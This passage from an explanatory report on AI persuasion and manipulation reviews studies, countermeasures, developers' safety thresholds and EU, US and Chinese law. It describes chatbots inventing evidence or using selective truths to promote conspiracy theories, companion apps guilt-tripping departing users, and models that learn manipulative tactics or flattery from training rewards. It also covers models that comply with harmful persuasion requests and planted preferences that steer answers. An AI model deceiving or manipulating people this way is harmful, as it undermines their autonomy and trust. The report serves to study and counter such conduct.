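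A slant that nobody chose is better called "bias". On the farm task, an agent with no assigned preference made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many teams use that agent, their reports will tend to agree, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Over-reliance describes the person rather than the system, and is usually defined as accepting wrong advice. For example, participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of cases when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. The AI's bias could be measured in that experiment, but Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that a judgement call has no correct answer against which to count mistakes. An analyst can therefore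 defer to the agent on everything without making an error that a reviewer could mark.

The size of the overall tilt depends on both the system and the person. If the agent favours option A with probability *q* and people follow it with probability *f*, the share of people who choose A is

*qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

| How often the agent favours A | A's share if people follow 86% of the time | A's share if people follow 60% of the time |
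|---|---|---|
| 91% | 80% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 80% is probably too high for an ordinary agent, which has no instruction to argue for its preference. But the table shows why the remedy depends on the cause. A company can even out the preference by deleting a planted instruction or, if the model learned the preference in training, by retraining it or having it make the case for both options. This removes the bias across all users, but a person who follows the agent 86% of the time is still letting it decide. To reduce that reliance, people have to change how they work, for example by writing down their own view before they ask.

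Expertise may help people resist an AI's influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals take a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. In the farm trial, however, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Checking for errors can help an expert catch an invalid solution, but it won't reveal that the agent was biased in choosing between two valid methods.

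Working without the agent could also have drawbacks. Eleven other people chose to do the farm analysis without AI, and 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The comparison is weak because people chose their own group and 55% of 11 is only six people. Still, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might also get more mistakes in their reports.

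## Matching countermeasures to the risk

Most countermeasures involve a trade-off. An organisation that bans its AI agent, for example, removes the agent's influence but also loses its help. Most countermeasures also interrupt only one mechanism. Checking a companion app's facts won't stop it from guilt-tripping users at bedtime, and deleting its record of a user's divorce won't correct its false claims. It therefore helps to ask which step a countermeasure interrupts, whether anyone has tested it on people, and what would be lost by using it.

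### Accuracy rules and corrections

The most informative tests of persuasion by argument concern conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Few would object to this kind of persuasion, but the experiment did not establish whether a chatbot could spread such theories just as easily.

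Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The studies excluded anyone who answered below 25 or above 75. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the studies, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

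| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the chatbot was not consistently more persuasive when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one, although very large shifts were more common when it argued against. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made hardly any difference. Participants also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory, so their own impressions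 gave them little protection.

The accuracy rule reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories by about 60% and barely affected the correction of them. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it once it had to stick to accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, and they account for somewhat under half of the rule's effect. When the model argued for the theory, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as without the rule. The researchers tested the rule in a separate study with new participants, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a randomised one, but the difference is large.

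Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory won't add an accuracy rule to their instructions, so developers would have to build it into the model. GPT-5.2 shows this is possible. When told to promote a theory, it tried in 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. However, a propagandist can choose a more compliant model or remove a model's safeguards, as the researchers did for their first study.

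Corrections also worked. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, then had a second chatbot rebut its false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the second chatbot had a full transcript and intervened within minutes. A person misled at home might never see a correction, and nobody else may know what they were told.

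### Why an accuracy rule can't stop selective truth

Suppose ten trials have tested the pharmacy's sleep supplement, two found a benefit, and the chatbot correctly describes those two without mentioning the other eight. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the customer would conclude that the supplement works. A rule about individual claims can't prevent this, because the problem is what the chatbot left out.

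An AI system can mislead people with true statements, a tactic Costello and colleagues call "paltering". This tactic probably explains much of the effect that remained under the accuracy rule. Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

A stricter rule could require the chatbot to include the strongest evidence against its own case, or forbid it to argue for false conclusions. Under either version, someone would have to judge the whole argument, which is feasible for chemtrails but not for a sugar tax, on which informed people disagree. Strict refusals would also hinder debating students and novelists, and sometimes people who have found a real conspiracy. Automated fact-checks rated 2% of the participants' conspiracy theories as true.

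### Labels and warnings

The simplest proposal is to label AI-written messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI had written the message, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost everyone believed the AI label, but it changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

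Calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust. Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when told that an AI rather than a human had written them. But a label naming the author doesn't show whether the message is one-sided. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI misled participants even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

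Warning people that a chatbot may be set up to persuade them seems to work better, at least in politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such systems can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly half. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

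The true benefit could be larger than half, because some of the change in both groups may not have been persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against people's initial view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. The benefit could also be smaller, because people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that it worked on them.

Warnings have been less effective in other settings. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning with labels made no significant difference, and even the largest reduction that fits the data would be little more than a third of the effect of active persuasion. Mor Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the biased writing assistant before and after the task, and "nothing helped". This may be because people can discount what the other side says in an argument,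 but depend on the system for their options when choosing a book or finishing a sentence.

A tool can also point out manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, the interface flagged manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Those people moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 for the others. They confronted the chatbot about manipulation in fewer than 5% of their messages. More often they disputed what it said or carried on.

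Every chatbot in that experiment was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't measure how false alarms would affect users. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent replies, an honest chatbot that writes 20 replies has a 64% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). Users might stop trusting good advice, or stop reading the flags.

Training might prepare people for manipulative systems. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes letting users practise on examples of AI failures. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in 1961 that weak versions of an argument can build resistance to stronger ones, much as vaccines do against disease. Researchers have tried this against misinformation, including with 90-second videos shown to about 5.4 million YouTube users, but success there doesn't show that it works against a chatbot that adapts to each reply.

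All of these measures could also block beneficial persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so making everyone more suspicious would probably weaken corrections as well as lies. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test whether it made people resist accurate corrections. Smith and colleagues found that after the researchers revealed the manipulation, people's trust in AI fell whether or not they had seen the flags.

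### Slower and shorter replies

If AI systems persuade people by supplying many claims quickly, developers could limit how much the systems write. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in the contests with debaters, the AI lost about 4 points when it was limited to human speed and length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also notes that prompting a model for shorter output can make it less persuasive.

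The limits also make the system less useful. Few people would wait 90 seconds for each reply when a competitor answers at once, and restricting the facts a system can use would weaken its corrections of conspiracy theories as well as its sales pitches.

Short answers can also leave out trade-offs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on 20 choices that depend on the user's values, and counted the answers that told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off. Normally almost none did, but when the user asked the model to keep it simple, between 15% and 55% did, depending on the model. A pharmacy that shortens its chatbot's replies could therefore cut arguments for the $60 supplement but also lose the sentence about the $15 one. Producing the answer in two stages reduced the share of these answers in most models, from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to zero for Haiku.

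A more selective limit would apply only when a chatbot argues for something the user didn't ask about, or when its owner stands to gain. Someone who asks about their blood-pressure tablets would then get an explanation without having to wait.

### Limits on data and memory

Limiting what a chatbot knows about people would probably do little to reduce political persuasion, because personal data added less than half a point on average in the largest test. Elsewhere the evidence conflicts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither personal context nor warmth made an assistant more persuasive, and that a neutral assistant without personal context persuaded people most. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranking shares moved closer to the ranking assigned to the AI when it drew on their personal context, although it gave everyone the same information about the shares. They felt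 more influenced but did not rate the AI worse.

The better argument for limits is that they could protect the few vulnerable people whom these averages leave out. Limits would also reduce the damage from leaks and blackmail, whether or not personalised arguments work.

The pharmacy's chatbot needs to know about the blood-pressure tablets to warn the customer about an interaction, so the company shouldn't delete everything. It could let the chatbot use stored facts for safety warnings but not for sales recommendations. *Remembered as Brief* gives another reason to distinguish between kinds of memory. Stored personal traits rarely led models to decide for the user, but a preference planted by the researchers led them to do so in 95% of DeepSeek's answers and 80% of Gemini's. The preference had a similar effect when it reached the model through an email, a search result or a document. Two of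 the five models almost always resisted it. A chatbot should therefore be most careful about storing instructions that didn't come from the user.

### Less friend-like companions, breaks and age checks

The most direct remedy for manipulative farewells is a plain goodbye. In the experiment with Jessie, people who received one left almost at once. The remedy has no obvious downside except for a company that profits from the extra time.

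Making the chatbot less friend-like is harder to get right. As Gausen points out, moderately friend-like systems created the strongest attachment, so partly toning down a very friend-like chatbot could make the problem worse. The coldest version in the four-week trial also upset some people at the end. A cooler manner might also make a chatbot more persuasive, if the neutral assistant's lead in *Personalized to Persuade* holds up. That lead may have more to do with length and readability than with warmth, because the separate effect of warmth disappeared once the analysis controlled for them.

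Reminders to take a break would help people who lose track of time. They would do less for someone who stays for lack of anyone else to talk to, and a reminder in the companion's own voice ("I'll be waiting for you") could become another farewell tactic. Neither the farewell experiments nor the four-week trials tested break reminders.

Age checks are meant to protect teenagers, whom the trials did not include. Even a check that catches most minors can wrongly restrict many adults. Suppose, for illustration, that an app has ten million users, 5% of them minors, and its check catches 90% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would correctly restrict 450,000 minors and wrongly restrict 475,000 adults. Those adults would then have to prove their age, usually by handing over more personal data, which works against limits on data collection. A check on companion apps alone would also miss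 teenagers who confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

### Changing the reward and auditing susceptible users

When training has taught a model to manipulate, the developer has to change what the training rewards. Filtering out bad conversations is a weaker remedy, since the simulated booking assistant switched to another tactic. Developers could drop users' immediate ratings from training, but those ratings also indicate which answers helped. Asking users again after a month might keep that information and exclude some of the approval that people later regret, but it would be slow, and people who had stopped using the chatbot might not answer.

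Any new reward can be gamed too. A developer that rewards disagreement to reduce flattery could end up with a chatbot that criticizes sound plans.

Whatever the reward, developers still need to check whether a model manipulates a small share of users. Auditing susceptible groups separately makes this easier to detect. In the made-up example of 20 susceptible people in 1,000, suppose the model manipulates only those 20, in one of every 20 conversations. An auditor who reads 60 of their conversations has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. An auditor who reads conversations chosen at random from all users would need about 3,000 for the same chance, or about 50 times as many.

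Doing this with real users requires the company to know who is lonely, in debt or easily led, which is the information that limits on data would keep from it. Using volunteers who agree to answer such questions would avoid most of this conflict. Simulated users would too, but they are a poor guide to how real people react. El-Sayed and colleagues also suggest using models to classify manipulative text. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) favours looking for patterns across a user's conversations, rather than checking single exchanges, to catch gradual influence.

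### Disclosing interests and getting a second opinion

The e-book experiment suggests that, for slanted assistance, disclosing whose interests the system serves can't replace removing the instruction to sell. People chose sponsored books more often after a warning with labels than when the chatbot had to hide its aim and so promoted the books more gently. A chatbot that followed a disclosure-only rule could therefore steer customers more strongly than one that discreetly broke it.

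The disclosure also has to come from someone other than the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' preferences influenced their answers, and that the answers almost never mentioned this influence. The company can disclose a sponsor or a system prompt, but it may not know about a preference that arose in training until an audit finds it.

After the farm trial, the researchers recommended that agents present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first, 凤凰网 reports. They tested neither remedy in the trial, but even people who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. Asking for the user's view first would therefore probably preserve some independence but not guarantee it.

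Presenting both sides makes sense when both are defensible. If a user asks whether the moon landing was faked, the strongest case for each side would include the arguments that raised belief in conspiracy theories by 12 points or more. Presenting both sides can therefore reduce one risk when a question is open but increase another when it is settled.

A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Without an assigned preference, the agent in the farm trial nearly always made the same choices, so asking it twice would mostly have produced the same answer. A model from another company might choose differently, or it might share the same habits because it learned from similar text. For important decisions, it would be safer to have a separate agent argue for each option and a person write down their own reasons before reading either argument. This could use up much of the time the agent saved.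 Herdagdelen and colleagues call for ways to measure deference and help experts recognise it. Such measurements would show whether the extra work was worthwhile.

### The evidence for each countermeasure

| Risk | Countermeasure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Accuracy rule | Good for false claims; selective truth remains |
| Argument | Correction afterwards | Good when immediate and specific |
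| Argument | Label saying an AI wrote it | Good evidence of little effect on policy messages |
| Argument | Warning about motives | Good in political chats; little benefit in shopping or writing |
| Argument and emotional tactics | Live flags on manipulative replies | Promising; false alarms untested |
| Argument | Slower, shorter replies | One direct experiment; clear cost to usefulness |
| Personalisation | Limits on data and memory | Conflicting for average users; little on vulnerable ones |
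| Emotional exploitation | Plain goodbye | Good for shortening unwanted stays |
| Attachment | Less friend-like behaviour | Moderate; a partial change may backfire |
| Attachment | Breaks and age checks | Weak; mostly reasoning |
| Learned tactics | Different training reward | Indirect |
| Learned tactics | Separate audits of susceptible users | Strong in theory; tested mainly in simulation |
| Slanted assistance | Disclosure of interests | Little protection in the e-book experiment |
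| Slanted assistance | Both sides' case, or a second opinion | Plausible but largely untested |
| Deliberate misuse | Refusals built into the model | Shown in one model; users can switch models |

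## Applying developers' thresholds and the law

Once an assessor has measured what a chatbot does and chosen countermeasures, someone has to decide whether the company can release it. Developers' own frameworks and the law both bear on that decision. The frameworks mostly concern harm on a very large scale. The law also protects individual customers, but usually only if someone can prove that the customers were harmed.

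### Google DeepMind's threshold

A frontier safety framework is a company's public account of which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra precautions. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, in an announcement by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level, if it meets four conditions:

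1. It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
2. It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts".
3. The change comes about over the course of people's interactions with the model.
4. The result would reasonably be "additional expected harm at severe scale".

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to promote a fake investment to 100,000 people. If 2% would have fallen for an ordinary message and 5% fall for the chatbot, and each victim loses $5,000, the additional harm is 0.03 × 100,000 × $5,000, or $15 million.

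Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for "severe", but OpenAI's sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The scam would have to be more than 10,000 times as large to meet OpenAI's threshold.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation purely as misuse. A companion app that learned in training to guilt-trip its users falls outside the threshold, however many people it affects, because no one is misusing it. The company's broader responsibility policies may cover such a case.

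Google DeepMind's framework labels its manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that the level may change substantially. In April 2026 the company introduced lower warning levels for less extreme risks, but only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment. For a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, the framework recommends protecting the model's files against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend costlier security, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly than a cyberattack and that society can defend itself.

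### How Gemini models have fared

When the threshold came out, a Google representative said that new tests were ready, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the first detailed results two months later. The test was similar to the nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues, but smaller. Of its 610 participants in the UK, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics, while the other 189 read flashcards.

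Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures of belief and behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate, but the researchers found no significant difference in how well the two models persuaded people. They concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold or come near the alert threshold, an earlier warning level that allows for progress between tests.

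The increase in manipulative cues played little part in that decision, although an assessor concerned with process harm would have judged the model worse because of it. The threshold concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve, so Google DeepMind relied mainly on efficacy and counted only outcome harms.

The finding of no difference between the models also offers limited reassurance. By the rule of thumb in the section on personalisation, comparing two groups of 400 people can reliably detect only differences of a fifth of a standard deviation or more. The company also doesn't publish the figure at which its alert would go off, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the result was.

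The tests have grown since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three in the earlier report, and includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation. The risk also extends beyond typed conversation. King wrote in March 2026 that the company still had to study how audio, video, images and the ability to act as an agent affect manipulation.

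If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would then approve or refuse the release. It may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since the new release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

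### A model below the threshold that agrees to almost anything

A capability threshold is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a harmful request. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade users of plainly harmful things, on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro tried in nearly every case, without any trick to get round its safeguards, whereas its predecessor had tried in 35%.

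Google DeepMind reports that outside testers put about 75,000 prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and that few replies were overtly harmful. This result and that of Kowal and colleagues can both be right, because the outside testers used a classifier to look for overt harm, whereas Kowal and colleagues counted attempts to persuade. A polite, well-argued message in favour of something terrible might count as an attempt to persuade without being classed as overtly harmful.

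Neither test measured whether anyone would have been persuaded, but both a model's refusal rate and its persuasiveness matter to the decision about release. In the political experiments, models far below any company's threshold moved people by ten points or more, so a model that rarely refuses is already useful to propagandists.

### What OpenAI and others do

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The company rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

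The new framework limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, because changing a nation's opinions takes time and people can change their minds back. Critics, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, called the decision not to track persuasion a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. The critics have a point about measurement, because a company that stops running a test before each release also loses the record that would show when a risk had grown.

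OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o ten days after the change. The old category covered a model's power to change people's minds, so it probably wouldn't have caught this version's habit of agreeing with them. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests, which is closer to the problem its users had experienced.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has centred on weapons and automated AI research, with no comparable threshold for persuasion. The company tests its models for deception and sycophancy as part of its alignment work. xAI's approach is closer to Google's. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks as the three dangerous capabilities that xAI assesses under its own framework. A developer's framework from November 2025, which the evaluation group METR (2025) has posted online,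 names manipulation as one of four primary risks.

### The European ban, element by element

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation. The bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban covers manipulative techniques, and an assessor has to establish every one of these elements:

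1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

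The second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the assessor doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that anyone's ability to decide was impaired. This makes it easier to apply than the first ban to a product for children.

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the bans mean. The Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. This can include tactics that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. According to the Act's preamble, the company also need not have meant to cause harm.

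Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and may build up over time. The Commission would weigh how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The preamble exempts legitimate medical treatment and ordinary commercial practices such as lawful advertising.

National authorities enforce the bans, and many governments appointed theirs late. No widely reported decision has yet applied either ban to a chatbot, so the assessor must rely on the text and the guidelines. In 2025 Italy fined the company behind Replika €5 million, but under data protection law, for handling personal data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act mainly concerned high-risk systems and would not change the bans on manipulation.

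### The code for general-purpose models

Article 5 covers AI systems and the people they affect, while a separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice published in July 2025 gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

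The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect are particular concerns. The description doesn't require an individual victim, so a model that could shift an election by a percentage point might come under the code even if no voter suffered significant harm.

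Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers these risks, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI committed itself in Europe to assessing a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework. The Commission gained the power to enforce the legal duties behind the code in August 2026.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal law specifically about manipulative chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

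In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.ai's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC uses such orders to gather information from companies, not to accuse them of wrongdoing. The same month Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The alleged harm to Prime customers could be measured in money, which is seldom possible when a chatbot has only kept someone talking.

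California's law on companion chatbots, known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators have several duties:

- They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise.
- They must have, and publish, a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.
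- If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- They must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more. An early version of the bill would also have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before it passed.

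China has gone furthest in regulating relationships between people and AI. Its internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025 and a final version in 2026. The draft, which applied to adults as well as children, prohibited emotional manipulation and services designed to replace human contact or make users dependent. It required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and stop promptly when a user asked to leave. A regulator could check the rule on leaving by reading the conversation.

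### One farewell under four sets of rules

Suppose a companion app available in Europe, California and China answers "goodnight" with "You're leaving already? I exist solely for you." In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a reply like this kept people talking an average of 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did.

Take an adult user first. The table applies the EU's ban on manipulative techniques.

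| Element | What the evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | The reply appeals to guilt, and the chatbot's claim about its existence is false | Whether the user believed it |
| "Purposefully" | Several popular apps send such replies | The app's system prompt, its training reward and any internal tests of farewells |
| Impaired ability to decide | People stayed longer on average | Whether they couldn't weigh the choice, or were only being polite |
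| A different decision | Random assignment shows that the reply caused the delay | Whether it also affects regular users, and for how long |
| Significant harm | Almost nothing | Effects on sleep, spending and relationships over months |

The outcome depends on the last row. If the reply kept the user for an extra 26 seconds every night, it would take up about 2.6 hours a year. Even the most effective farewell in the study, which added 82 seconds, would take just over eight. Hardly anyone would call that significant harm. The case would look different if the reply worked much better on people attached to the app, and kept them up until two in the morning or led them to pay for a subscription they couldn't afford, but nobody has measured whether it does.

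The missing evidence about purpose is easier to get, at least for an authority that can demand documents. If an internal test showed that making users feel guilty lengthened sessions, and the developer then decided to keep doing it, that would be strong evidence of purpose. If a character was clingy because its author wrote it that way, and the app otherwise handled goodbyes normally, that would be evidence against it.

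If the user is 15, the assessor would do better to rely on the second ban, which doesn't require proof of a purposeful technique. They would still need to show that harm is likely and that the app exploits something about being 15, for instance by comparing teenagers' reactions with adults'. The farewell experiments don't provide that comparison because they included only adults. Loneliness alone isn't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, so a lonely man of 45 would have to rely on the first ban.

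In California, the reply probably doesn't violate SB 243. The statute doesn't cover guilt trips, and a user who knows that the companion is an AI needs no further notice. The operator doesn't have to send a reminder to a minor who talks for less than three hours. The assessor should still check how the operator decides who is a minor, because its duties depend on what it knows. The assessor should also check how the chatbot responds when a user who is thinking of suicide says "goodbye". If it treats that message as an ordinary farewell and pleads for attention, the operator may lack the procedure the law requires.

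The FTC would face the same gap as the EU's authorities, since 26 seconds isn't a substantial injury and users can close the app. The Chinese draft wouldn't require proof of harm. Answering a user's request to leave with a plea to stay would conflict with the draft's duty to stop promptly, though an assessor would have to check the case against the final text.

On this evidence, the reply is probably lawful for adults in Europe and California, uncertain for European teenagers, and hard to defend in China. A lawyer advising the company would also need to see the company's own test results, which could change these conclusions. Replacing the reply with a plain goodbye would cost the company less than establishing whether the reply is lawful.

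### What the European wording leaves out

Some of the best criticism of Article 5 concerns the 2021 draft, which banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of age or disability, and only where the harm was physical or psychological. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) argued that this missed what is new about AI. Machine learning can find an individual's weak point, act on it at the right moment and keep trying indefinitely, which is a greater danger than images flashed too briefly for people to notice. Because each person sees something different, the public can't compare experiences.

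Lawmakers fixed part of this in the final text, which covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that people can perceive, as well as financial harm. But the second ban still treats people as vulnerable only if they belong to a recognised category. It doesn't cover a chatbot that learns that a customer gives in at the third request, even though this is the kind of weakness Cohen had in mind.

Other criticisms apply to the final version almost unchanged. "Purposefully" is hard to prove when a tactic emerged from training. The Commission helps by interpreting the word according to what the technique objectively does, but a company can reply that nobody chose the tactic and that it appeared in 2% of conversations. A court might find that persuasive despite the guidelines. Regulators could partly address this problem by asking when the company learned of the tactic and what it did next.

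The requirement of "significant harm" is a bigger obstacle, especially when many people each lose a little. If the pharmacy's chatbot misleads 100,000 customers into paying $45 too much each, they lose $4.5 million in total, but few would call their own loss significant. The guidelines allow authorities to consider scale, but it is unclear how far scale can make up for small individual losses. Some harms are collective. If a writing assistant tilts a million essays on the death penalty in one direction, it may be impossible to identify any one person who is worse off.

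The law is harder to apply to slow influence. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the draft published by the OECD's AI observatory, points out that a system which learns what people like also changes what they like. After a year, a user may sincerely prefer what the app has taught them to prefer, without having made any single decision that could be called distorted. The essay recommends adding harm to people's time and autonomy to the harms the Act lists, and treating any measurable psychological difference as a vulnerability if a system exploits it. The final Act recognises harm that accumulates, but an assessor still has to connect it to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.

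The usual reply is that wider wording would cover ordinary advertising and advice. A gripping television series takes up people's time, as its makers intend. An advertiser who shows umbrellas to people in rainy towns exploits a measurable difference. Cohen describes an app that uses peer pressure and emotional appeals to help people stop smoking, and doesn't count it as manipulation because its users share its aim and know what it is doing. A ban on all emotional influence would cover that app, and so would a badly drafted ban on harm to autonomy.

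The reply is a convincing argument against dropping the harm requirement altogether, but a weaker one against narrow rules on particular practices, such as a duty to let people leave when they say goodbye. Such a rule wouldn't restrict umbrella advertisements or stop-smoking apps, and an authority could enforce it by counting the replies that break it, without waiting months to see who was harmed. But companies can switch to a tactic that the rules don't list, or training can produce one. For example, a chatbot forbidden to plead with departing users could instead start its most interesting story shortly before a user's usual bedtime.
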